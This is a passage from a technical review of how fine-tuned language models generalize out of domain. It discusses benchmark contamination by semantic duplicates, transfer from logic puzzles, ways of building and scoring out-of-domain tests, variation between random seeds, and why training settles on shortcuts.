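The researchers were concerned about contamination that ordinary filters miss. A semantic duplicate of a test question has different wording but the same underlying logic, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In Olmo 3's training data, the researchers found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard filtering method they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

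To measure the effect of such data, they split a benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark. The clearest result came from MuSR's 250 murder mysteries. Each is a long story that a language model wrote from a tree of facts, and Olmo 3 has to decide which of two suspects is guilty. The control was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles.

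| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New story from the same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| One irrelevant branch of facts changed | 85.7% | 86.0% | 28.3% |
| All irrelevant branches changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| Most similar texts in Olmo's SFT data | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
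| Most similar texts in Olmo's RL data | – | 65.3% | 26.7% |

The model gained about 20 points on mysteries it had never seen, and it gained as much from training on rewritten stories as on exact copies. It had therefore learned something that applies to MuSR mysteries in general. This need not be a lexical cue, because MuSR builds its mysteries around means, motive and opportunity, and the model could have learned to check each suspect for all three. That method is sound for these stories, but it may not help much with puzzles built another way.

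The last two rows are weaker evidence than they seem for Spiesberger and colleagues' conclusion that duplication, not mere similarity, produces the gain. They found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in Olmo's fine-tuning data, so even the "most similar" texts were not very similar. For the unseen half, training on different mysteries from the same source, none meant to be a duplicate, raised accuracy by 20 points. The gain on unseen questions seems to come from training on examples made in the same way.

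The other two benchmarks gave different results. On ZebraLogic, exact copies of half the questions raised accuracy on the other half from 36.9% to 43.4%, but semantic duplicates did not help, and the most heavily rewritten ones lowered that accuracy to 28.4%. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark.

Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on the unseen half of MBPP from 46.4% to 53.6%. It also raised accuracy on the control, another set of Python exercises called HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. That rise is only about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half by only 2.4 points, and accuracy on HumanEval fell to 49.2%. The semantic duplicates may have helped more because they included several different solutions to each problem, with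 a comment explaining each line.

This counterexample matters more than one benchmark out of three usually would, because HumanEval was the only good control. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, and a model that close to chance may show no gain even if its reasoning has improved. ZebraLogic's control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, which test a different skill. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the flat control scores only weak evidence against transfer. They recommend choosing a control that is from the same field and on which the model scores well above chance. By that standard, their experiments show that gains spread within MuSR but do not establish whether they extend beyond it.

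### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Few developers would knowingly train a model only on copies of a test, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common semantic duplicates are in practice. Their estimate was about 4 per 10,000 training examples for any given MBPP question. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with rewritten MuSR mysteries, four for each question in one half of the benchmark. The comparison model trained on all 10,000 ordinary examples.

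After ten passes through the data, the advantage on unseen mysteries was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The Olmo result is the least secure because there was no difference on unseen questions halfway through training, and part of the final gap came from the comparison model falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. Both Qwen models already had a significant advantage at the halfway point.

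The rate is realistic for each question, but MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the training data. Results on the unseen half probably depend on that total rather than on the rate per question. A 5% share is plausible for simple programming exercises, which are common online, but less plausible for murder mysteries of this kind. The contaminated Qwen3-8B also improved modestly on TrueDetective, so its gain on MuSR may not have been entirely shallow.

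### From abstract logic to everyday questions

Another approach is to train on problems that share almost no wording with the tests. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on three kinds of abstract puzzle. For deduction, the model finds truth values that satisfy a logical formula. For induction, it continues a number sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30. For abduction, it works backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true. The puzzles contain hardly any cues such as "may" or "nobody", so these cues cannot carry over to questions in ordinary English.

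The researchers had two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, write worked solutions to about 16,000 puzzles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on these solutions, using each kind of puzzle separately and a mixture. They also compared full fine-tuning with three other methods. LoRA trains added matrices that modify the existing ones. Up-scaling inserts new layers and trains only those. Upcycling adds a second version of some of the model's internal blocks and a router that chooses between the versions.

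Each student model had 32 trained versions, one for each combination of two teachers, four training sets and four methods. The researchers tested every version on five realistic benchmarks: TrueDetective, αNLI (the same kind of task as aNLI), WinoWhy (judging explanations), FOLIO (logic in plain English) and RECV (checking claims against evidence). For each method, the table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks, first as the mean of the method's eight versions and then for the best of the eight.

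| Method | Llama, mean | Llama, best | Qwen, mean | Qwen, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | – | 68.4% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 59.2% | 66.3% | 67.9% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 58.2% | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Up-scaling | 55.1% | 58.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Upcycling | 54.4% | 57.1% | 69.4% | 71.0% |

The largest gain Cao and colleagues report, 14.6 points, is for one version of Llama on one benchmark, WinoWhy, where it rose from 48.6% to 63.2%. Other versions of Llama fell to as low as 20.9% on the same benchmark. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the best version of Llama gained 3.8 points and the best version of Qwen gained 2.6. Only 30 of the 64 trained versions beat the model they started from. Upcycling was the most reliable method for Qwen, where it improved seven of the eight upcycled versions, but it had the lowest mean for Llama.

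Gains on the puzzles were much larger than gains on the realistic benchmarks and did not predict them. One up-scaled Llama went from 14% to 70% on the deduction puzzles, while its average on the realistic benchmarks fell by 3.5 points. The researchers' conclusion that deduction transfers best, followed by induction and abduction, depends on picking the best versions. Averaged over all methods and both teachers, Llama did best after training on abduction (56.0%) and worst after deduction (54.0%).

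LoRA beat full fine-tuning in only 6 of 16 direct comparisons. This is a weak test of the advantage Ma and colleagues found for lighter updates, because LoRA here trained nearly half as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

Llama's results were more consistent across versions than the averages suggest. Its accuracy rose on RECV in 31 of 32 versions, by about five points on average, and on FOLIO in 30 of 32. On TrueDetective, it fell in 31 of 32. The consistent gains are better evidence of transfer than the 14.6-point maximum, since picking a lucky version could not produce them, but the benefit clearly depended on the task. Qwen3-8B started at 40.1% on TrueDetective, well above chance, and one upcycled version reached 47.8%. So training on unrelated puzzles can raise accuracy on this benchmark when the model can already do the task.

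It is less clear that the models learned logic from the puzzles. The Llama teacher solved only 33% of the deduction test puzzles and 16% of the abduction ones, and the researchers did not remove its wrong solutions from the training data. Yet a Llama student trained on that teacher's abduction solutions got the highest RECV score, 81.7%. If most of those solutions were wrong, the student probably benefited more from practice in writing out steps than from the reasoning in them. Comparing the students with others trained on equally long solutions to an unrelated task would help test this, but the study compared them only with the untrained models and the teachers.

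## What can failure on an out-of-domain test prove?

A low score on an out-of-domain test shows that whatever a model used on the in-domain test works less well on other questions. The model may have relied on a shortcut, as researchers often conclude, but the new test may also be harder, require a different answer format, contain wrong labels or depend on facts the model never learned. High scores can mislead too, and how much either result proves depends on how the researchers built the test and what else they measured.

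### How to build an out-of-domain test

Suppose the team that wrote the printer questions wants to know whether its model learned everyday inference or just the word "may". Balancing "may" in the old questions would reveal reliance on that word, but not on cues the team has overlooked. For a broader test, the team needs new questions:

1. Name the skill precisely enough to decide which changes should not matter. Here the skill is choosing the conclusion that a few stated facts support, so the topic and wording should not matter.
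2. List the cues in the training questions. Gardner and colleagues' z-test finds telling words, a partial-input test finds patterns within the options, and the team can check length and word overlap separately.
3. Change the source and vocabulary by having other people write questions on other topics. Keep the number of options, the answer format and the number of facts the same, so that these cannot cause a fall in accuracy.
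4. Ask people who wrote none of the questions to answer a mixed sample from both sets. If they do worse on the new ones, those are harder or have less reliable labels.
5. Run a partial-input test on the new set.
6. Test the base model on both sets, using the same prompt and scoring program as for the fine-tuned model.

Using test examples from new writers helps because, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, these examples lack the original annotators' cues. But this holds only for habits that differ between people. Both groups of writers may, for example, use negation to write contradictions.

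The team should run the partial-input test in two ways. The usual way is to train and test a new classifier on the new answer options alone, which shows whether those options contain cues to the correct answer. The team should also test the classifier it trained on the old options on the new ones, without retraining it. If that classifier beats chance, the two sets share cues, and a model could use the same shortcut on both.

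### How much of the gain carried over?

The last step is easy to leave out. Kejriwal and Shen's commonsense matrix had no row for the base model, so it could not show how much of each score came from fine-tuning. With the base model's scores, the team can calculate the transferred share:

transferred share = (out-of-domain score after − before) / (in-domain score after − before)

The table shows three invented models with identical scores after fine-tuning.

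| Model | In-domain, before → after | Out-of-domain, before → after | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% → 90% | 50% → 70% | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| B | 60% → 90% | 70% → 70% | 0/30 = 0 |
| C | 60% → 90% | 76% → 70% | −6/30 = −0.2 |

A team that tested only the fine-tuned models would see the same 20-point drop in all three cases, even though two thirds of A's gain carried over to the new questions, none of B's did, and fine-tuning made C worse at them. The video model that Shin and colleagues fine-tuned resembles B, since it gained 40.5 points on SSv2 and none on Perception Test.

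The transferred share is only as precise as the gains used to calculate it. If the new test has 500 questions, A's 20-point gain has a margin of error of about six points, so the share could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9 even if the in-domain gain were exact. The share is much less precise when the gains are small. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten MBPP problems, it gained 7.2 points on unseen MBPP problems and 11.7 on HumanEval. That gives a share of 1.6, but the HumanEval gain is so uncertain that the true share could be close to 0 or above 3.

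The share also treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another, although one test may leave less room for improvement. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) avoids this with a measure called retention, which is the gain from training only on other domains divided by the gain from training on all domains, including the tested one. Both gains are measured against the untrained model on the same test. If training that included the second team's own questions would have raised A from 50% to 75%, A's retention would be 20/25, or 0.8. But researchers also need training examples from the new domain to calculate retention.

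### When a ratio misleads

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a similar ratio to measure whether training on mathematics helps with other tasks. For each benchmark, they divide the model's gain by the base model's score, so a rise from 10% to 15% counts as a gain of 50%. They average these relative gains within each group of benchmarks to get ΔR, and define the Transferability Index as

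TI = 100 × ΔR(other tasks) / ΔR(mathematics)

A positive index means that the other tasks improved along with mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in three ways. One version used SFT on solutions from a larger model that had answered without its extended "thinking" mode. Its index for other reasoning tasks was +741.5, which comes from these scores:

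| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 16.0 | +23% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 13.0 | +40% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 77.2 | +28% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 22.7 | −19% |
| **Average, mathematics** | | | **+18%** |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 48.7 | +14% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 23.5 | −21% |
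| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 69.3 | +548% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 35.0 | −7% |
| **Average, other reasoning** | | | **+134%** |

ACPBench accounts for the whole positive result. Without it, the average for other reasoning is −4% and the index is about −25. The base model's score of 10.7 is also suspiciously low. Huan and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions from ACPBench, and guessing among four options would give 25. The base model may often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. If so, much of the jump to 69.3 comes from answering in a readable format rather than from better planning.

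The index is inflated further by its small denominator, since this version improved by only 18% on mathematics. Part of that gain is also unreliable. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so a rise from 9.3 to 13.0 amounts to about one more correct answer.

A version trained with RL improved much more on mathematics, by 176% on average, and slightly more on the other reasoning tasks, by 148%. Yet its index is only about 84 when calculated from its individual scores (Huan and colleagues report 79.6). The other model's index is almost nine times higher, even though that model improved less on both kinds of task.

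Measuring gains in points reduces the distortion but does not remove it. The SFT version gained 4.6 points on mathematics and 14.0 on other reasoning, so its transferred share is about 3. When the in-domain gain is this small, reporting the gain on each benchmark is better than calculating a ratio.

### Other reasons for a low score

Even a correctly measured drop can have causes other than shortcuts, such as wrong labels. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times and found 526 of 9,815 test examples that every run got wrong. Some of these examples have doubtful labels. In one, the hypothesis attributes a figure about empty hospital beds to a report that the premise never mentions, but the official label is entailment.

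Datasets can also follow different labelling rules, so a correct answer on one would be wrong on another. For this reason, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2026) removed all neutral examples before comparing models across NLI datasets.

Other examples that all 100 BERT runs missed require knowledge. A model has to know how long forearms are to see that something the length of a forearm is not a couple of inches long. A model could reason well and still get this wrong. If a new test has more such questions than the old one, that alone will lower the score.

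Changes in answer format can look like changes in ability. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. Two runs scored about 76% and left out the requested final answer line on 10% and 3% of questions. The third scored 68.7% and left it out on 41%. Its accuracy on logic questions also fell sharply, so format probably explains only part of the difference.

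A shift in a model's default answer can have a similar effect. In one comparison, changing the random seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that conclusions about their reliability could also change with the prompt's wording or the method used to score the text.

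A test on which every model scores near the bottom cannot reveal partial progress. In one part of HANS, the model must recognize that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". All 100 BERT runs scored between 0% and 4% on it, although their scores on other parts differed widely. Scores near chance cause the same problem, as with Olmo 3 on TrueDetective.

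Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had. Both of Huan and colleagues' SFT versions fell from 69% to about 42% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. They also fell from 35.7% to about 3% on HaluEval, a test of telling factual statements from invented ones. Random yes/no answers would score much higher than 3%, so these models had probably stopped giving answers that could be scored automatically. If a model no longer follows a reasoning test's instructions, its score is weak evidence of what it learned from the mathematics problems.

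Human accuracy cannot rule out all of these explanations, because different things are hard for people and for models. A few spelling mistakes barely affect a person but can make a small model answer incorrectly.

### Does a little training close the gap?

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) suggests a way to narrow down why a model fails a challenge set, a test designed to expose a weakness. Researchers train the model further on a small number of examples from the challenge set, then retest it on the original test and on challenge examples held out from that training.

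If the gap closes and the original score doesn't drop, the first round of training probably lacked examples of this kind. If neither score changes, the model seems unable to adapt, at least from so few examples. If the original score falls, the two datasets may conflict, or the model may have learned cues specific to the challenge set.

Liu and colleagues applied this to two NLI models from before BERT, using altered MultiNLI questions. One set added the phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the logic, but the word "not" pushed models towards "contradiction". Another set added "and true is true". On both sets, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for ESIM, one of the models, without harming its score on the original questions. Neither model improved much on questions with spelling errors.

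Closing the gap does not prove that a model has dropped its shortcut, since it could have learned to ignore the added phrase. On a set of questions about numbers, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, though it got worse on the original test. It is unlikely to have learned to reason about quantities from so little data. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on this set. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral.

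If researchers give the base model the same extra training, they can also check whether the original fine-tuning made the new task easier to learn.

### Other reasons for a high score

The questions about numbers are also an out-of-domain test with cues of its own. A model that has never trained on them can still use cues that they share with its original training data. Štefánik and colleagues found that question-answering datasets from different sources often contain the same shortcuts.

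A partial-input test will miss some shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, illustrate this by adding one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. A with B means entailment, for example, while A with F and C with B both mean contradiction. Neither letter gives away the label by itself, so a classifier that sees only one sentence can't use the code, but a model that sees both can get every answer right from the letters alone.

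They then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. With that extra word, it solved about 15% of the questions that it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. In one, the noun is "camera", and the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying. The classifier correctly chose contradiction, probably because its training data contained several examples of children smiling at cameras. A person given only this information would have no good reason to choose that label. The experiment shows that such cues exist, but not how much a model relies on them when it can read the whole premise.

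A model may also have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, in pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting this in their models, and both were mostly inconclusive. Testing the base model helps somewhat, because memorised answers should raise its score before any fine-tuning. But fine-tuning could make it easier for a model to produce answers it had already memorised.

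### Do different out-of-domain tests agree?

If out-of-domain tests all measured one general ability, a model that did well on one should do well on the others. Boglioni and colleagues tested this with eight models from three families, OPT, OLMo 2 and SmolLM, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 128 examples from either SNLI or MultiNLI and tested it on seven other NLI datasets. With the neutral examples removed, guessing would score 50%. Two of the models trained on SNLI show how much the choice of test matters:

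| Test | OPT 30B | SmolLM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8% | 62.6% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 68.8% |
| PAWS (pairs with similar words but often different meanings) | 49.7% | 76.3% |

The models are almost equal in-domain, but OPT does better on SciTail by 14 points and SmolLM does better on PAWS by 27. A researcher who used only one of these tests could conclude that either model generalizes better, depending on the test.

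Comparing final scores across models can also mislead, because models that do better in-domain usually do better elsewhere too. Two out-of-domain tests can therefore appear to agree just because stronger models score higher on both. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) addresses this with effective robustness, the difference between a model's accuracy on the new test and the accuracy expected from its in-domain score.

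Boglioni and colleagues calculated this difference at many points during each training run:

e = out-of-domain accuracy − f(in-domain accuracy)

Here f is a curve fitted to the scores from training. A positive e means that the model does better on the new test than its in-domain score predicts. The researchers then measured how closely the values of e for two tests rose and fell together, using a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

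They found no overall pattern. Whether progress on one test went with progress on another depended on the model. For models trained on MultiNLI, for example, the partial correlation between PAWS and RTE, a general entailment dataset, was 0.56 for SmolLM and −0.99 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

Some pairs of datasets were correlated more consistently than this conclusion suggests. Scores on HANS and ANLI, two datasets designed to make models fail, had a positive partial correlation in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training set, and the exception was −0.02. Many of the other scores were near chance. After training on MultiNLI, the OPT models scored 46% to 51% on PAWS and on WNLI, another small entailment dataset, so changes in those scores may be mostly noise. The results are a good reason to use several tests, but they are weaker evidence that generalization has no common component.

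Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked which tests are still useful. They collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from recent research and fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. For 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored over 90% in-domain and lost at most three points on the out-of-domain test. These tests can no longer expose a weakness in such models.

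Researchers could reach opposite conclusions depending on which out-of-domain test they picked. Among models with at least 85% in-domain accuracy, the best score was 97.9% on Breaking NLI, which tests simple word knowledge, but only 49.6% on the hardest part of ANLI.

Gupta and colleagues also used CheckLists, collections of simple tests for specific abilities such as handling negation or synonyms. All 19 models scored over 89% at recognising duplicate questions, but none scored over 95% on even half of the 53 CheckList tests for that task. Larger models usually did better, though not on every test.

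### The same training can produce different models

Even a well-chosen test may give different results if researchers repeat the fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs all started from the same pretrained model and used the same data. Only the order of the examples and the starting values of the small output layer changed. The results were nearly identical on MultiNLI but not on the HANS questions where word overlap suggests the wrong answer:

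| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, misleading word overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |

The last two rows each cover part of the second row. A team that trained only one model might find that it never notices when the subject and object are swapped, or that it usually does. Every run still accepted at least 93% of the true entailments with high word overlap, so the better runs were not just guessing and had learned to tell some true inferences from false ones.

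All 100 runs failed on other parts of HANS, so the conclusion that BERT relied on overlap is sound. But any single estimate of how much it relied on overlap depends partly on luck.

The number of questions offers little protection against this. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, traced the instability to questions that resemble one another. The variance of an accuracy score has two parts:

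Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [sum of each question's variance + sum of the covariances between questions]

Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of a test's 1,000 questions right. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the score between runs is 1.6 points. If the questions come from five templates and the model gets either all or none of each template's questions right, the standard deviation is about 22 points, the same as on a test with five independent questions. Zhou and colleagues found that covariance between answers to different questions accounted for most of the variation on the unstable datasets. After adjusting for the number of questions, the standard deviation on one set of number questions was up to 27 times that on MultiNLI.

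Newer and larger models' scores can also vary with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's 7.7-point range across three seeds was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or training recipe. They calculated that reliably detecting a true difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. Scores vary more on some tasks than others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found standard deviations of about 4 points on RTE and COPA but only 0.3 on QQP, a much larger dataset of duplicate questions.

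The base model can also depend on chance. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In every training example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

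The median model scored 89% on new examples of the same kind. On examples that mixed the two regions, scores ranged from 7% to 50%, and neither in-domain accuracy nor pretraining loss predicted them well. For most of the models that Yang and Park fine-tuned repeatedly, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. The task is artificial and the models are tiny, but the experiment shows that a failure can come from the particular base model rather than from the fine-tuning data or method.

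### A convincing combination of tests

A stronger design would combine tests with different weaknesses. The team could retest its model on the old questions with the known cues balanced, on new questions from at least two other sources, and on unrelated tasks that the base model could already do. Each pattern of results would favour a different explanation.

| Old questions, cues balanced | New sources | Unrelated tasks | Most likely explanation |
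|---|---|---|---|
| Gain mostly disappears | No gain | Unchanged | A shortcut based on the known cues |
| Gain remains | No gain, but a little extra training closes the gap | Unchanged | Narrow training data or an unfamiliar format |
| Gain remains | No gain, even after extra training | Unchanged | Missing knowledge, unreliable labels or questions that are too hard |
| Gain shrinks | Worse than the base model | Worse | Forgetting |
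| Gain remains | Clear gains on several | Unchanged | A transferable skill, or an ability the base model already had |

For the last row, the team would also need to check that a classifier trained on the old cues scores at chance on the new questions. Otherwise, the gains could come from a shortcut that works on both the old and new questions. Every row requires several training runs, preferably from more than one base model, and the team should choose the tests before seeing any results.

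Failure on an out-of-domain test can prove that a gain depends on something particular to the original data. It does so if, for example, people find the new questions no harder, the base model scores well above chance on them, and repeated training runs gain 30 points in-domain and nothing elsewhere. If balancing the known cues removes the gain, those cues are the likely cause. If the gain remains, the model may have learned a sound method that works only on questions constructed in one way, as may have happened with the MuSR mysteries.

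## Why does training settle on a shortcut, and can it be steered away?

Models have learned shortcuts even on tasks where researchers could prove that the model was able to represent the right rule, so being too small can't be the only reason a model misses it. Training rewards right answers on the training examples, and many different rules can produce those answers. The rule a model learns depends partly on how simple each one is and how quickly training can find it.

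### When the wrong rule is shorter

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analyse an idealised learner that always picks the shortest rule, measured in bits, that fits its training data. They call a rule a shortcut if it fits every training example and is shorter than the intended rule.

One of their examples is the task of recognising strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Suppose the training data contains every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a lookup table that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else makes no mistakes on this data. Listing two strings can take fewer bits than describing how to compare the lengths of two blocks, but the table wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string of the right form.

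In another example, points are joined into rings and two points are marked. The right answer is "yes" only if the marked points are opposite each other on the same ring. In the training data, the marked points are either opposite each other on one ring or on two separate rings, so a learner can get every training example right by checking only whether they are connected. That rule fails when the marked points share a ring but aren't opposite each other.

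A preference for short rules is usually helpful. If a rule of L bits fits n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate on new examples from the same source ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples has an error rate of at most 0.7%, with 95% confidence. This guarantee applies to both shortcuts and the intended rule, but only on data from the same source as the examples.

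Yang and colleagues also trained small six-layer models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step, because real networks don't explicitly search for the shortest rule. In six experiments, they planted a pattern that matched the answer in training but not in the out-of-domain test. In one, an earlier intermediate result always equalled the final answer during training. Models given all the earlier steps scored at least 99.7% in-domain but between 0.3% and 14.7% out of domain, where 70% to 99% of their answers were those the pattern predicted. Models given only the current subproblem had no access to the pattern and scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

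Hiding irrelevant text therefore worked very well here, but it requires someone to know in advance which text is irrelevant. The experiments are also an extreme case, because the planted pattern fitted the training data perfectly and so nothing in the data favoured the intended rule. Most real cues have exceptions, and the errors these cause during training can push a model to learn more than the cue.

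### A rule that BERT could represent but did not learn

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this with imperfect cues in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). Their task, SimpleLogic, uses facts and if-then rules with a vocabulary of 150 adjectives. For example, a problem might state that Alice is kind and calm, that anyone kind and calm is brave, and that anyone brave is happy. The model must decide whether it follows that Alice is happy, which takes two steps here. The format is fixed and the adjectives have no meaning in the task, so neither variety of wording nor world knowledge can affect the answer.

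To prove that BERT can represent a complete solution, the researchers worked out suitable parameters themselves. In their construction, the first layer reads the problem, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions earlier layers have established. With these parameters, the 12-layer BERT-Base solved every problem of up to ten steps.

They then trained ordinary BERT-Base models on problems of up to six steps, generated in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The "answers first" method decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules consistent with that. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but some problems are more common under one than the other. Guessing would get 50% of the answers right.

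| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 80.3% | 55.2% |

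Training on both kinds of problem did not fix the failure. A small change to the answers-first method, which increased the number of ways to prove a statement, still brought accuracy on six-step problems close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The results support this for the model trained on answers-first problems, which scored only 66.9% on one-step rules-first problems. The conclusion fits the model trained on rules-first problems less well, because that model scored over 99% on answers-first problems of up to two steps. It may have learned to follow short chains and relied on something else for longer ones.

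The model relied partly on the number of rules in the problem. In the rules-first data, the answer is "true" in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. This pattern comes from logic rather than writing habits. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so problems with more rules tend to have more true answers. The average length of the rules is also a cue, because rules with more conditions apply less often. Zhang and colleagues argue that such cues are inherent in logic problems and will appear in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid them.

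### When the shortcut comes first

A model can also learn a shortcut before it learns the rule. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, observed this with chains of 12 variables, where each variable equals the previous one or its negative. For example, if a = 1, b = −a, c = b and d = −c, then b and c are −1 and d is 1. The model is given the statements in random order and has to work out the value of every variable.

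The intended method follows the chain one link at a time. But a model can find the last variable with a shortcut, by counting the minus signs in the whole problem. The last variable is 1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd.

The researchers trained BERT and a related model, ALBERT, on this task without pretraining. Both learned the last variable before most of the others, which suggests that they were counting minus signs. Meanwhile, their accuracy fell on a variable near the start of the chain that they had already learned. Accuracy on the last variable later fell too, then rose again with the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had replaced the shortcut with a method that worked on the whole chain.

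To test whether the shortcut got in the way of the rule, researchers trained some models on only the first five variables and others on those five plus the last one. Although the second group had more information, when tested on all 12 variables, its BERT did worse on the sixth and its ALBERT did worse on the seventh than the versions trained on only the first five.

Pretrained versions of both models learned the last variable no earlier than the others, so they seem to have avoided the shortcut. Pretraining had already given BERT components that link repeated occurrences of the same token and others that link neighbouring tokens, and following the chain requires both. When the researchers trained a new model to imitate just these two patterns on random tokens, it also seemed to avoid the shortcut. The pretrained models probably did not avoid it by understanding the symbols, since replacing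 the equals and minus signs with arbitrary tokens did not hurt pretrained BERT.

Their explanation is that pretrained BERT learns to follow the chain before it can learn the shortcut. That fits the results, although the evidence for the shortcut is indirect and scores varied a lot between runs. If the explanation is right, the rule a model learns depends on what it could do before fine-tuning, as well as on which rule is simpler.

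### Do larger models and longer training help?

Pretraining gave RoBERTa-Large some protection against the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests, but a little fine-tuning removed most of it. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) joined each NLI premise and hypothesis into one sentence with a blank between them. The model's answer was whichever of "yes", "maybe" or "no" it gave the highest probability in the blank. This let them test the model before any fine-tuning, when it scored 51.1% on MultiNLI and 62.6% on HANS.

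After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, the model scored 84.3% on MultiNLI but only 54.8% on HANS. On the HANS questions with misleading word overlap, its accuracy fell below 10%. Fine-tuning on SNLI and on QQP, the set of duplicate questions, also raised in-domain scores but lowered scores on tests with misleading overlap.

Utama and colleagues treated this as forgetting and added a penalty for moving the parameters away from their pretrained values:

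loss = α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

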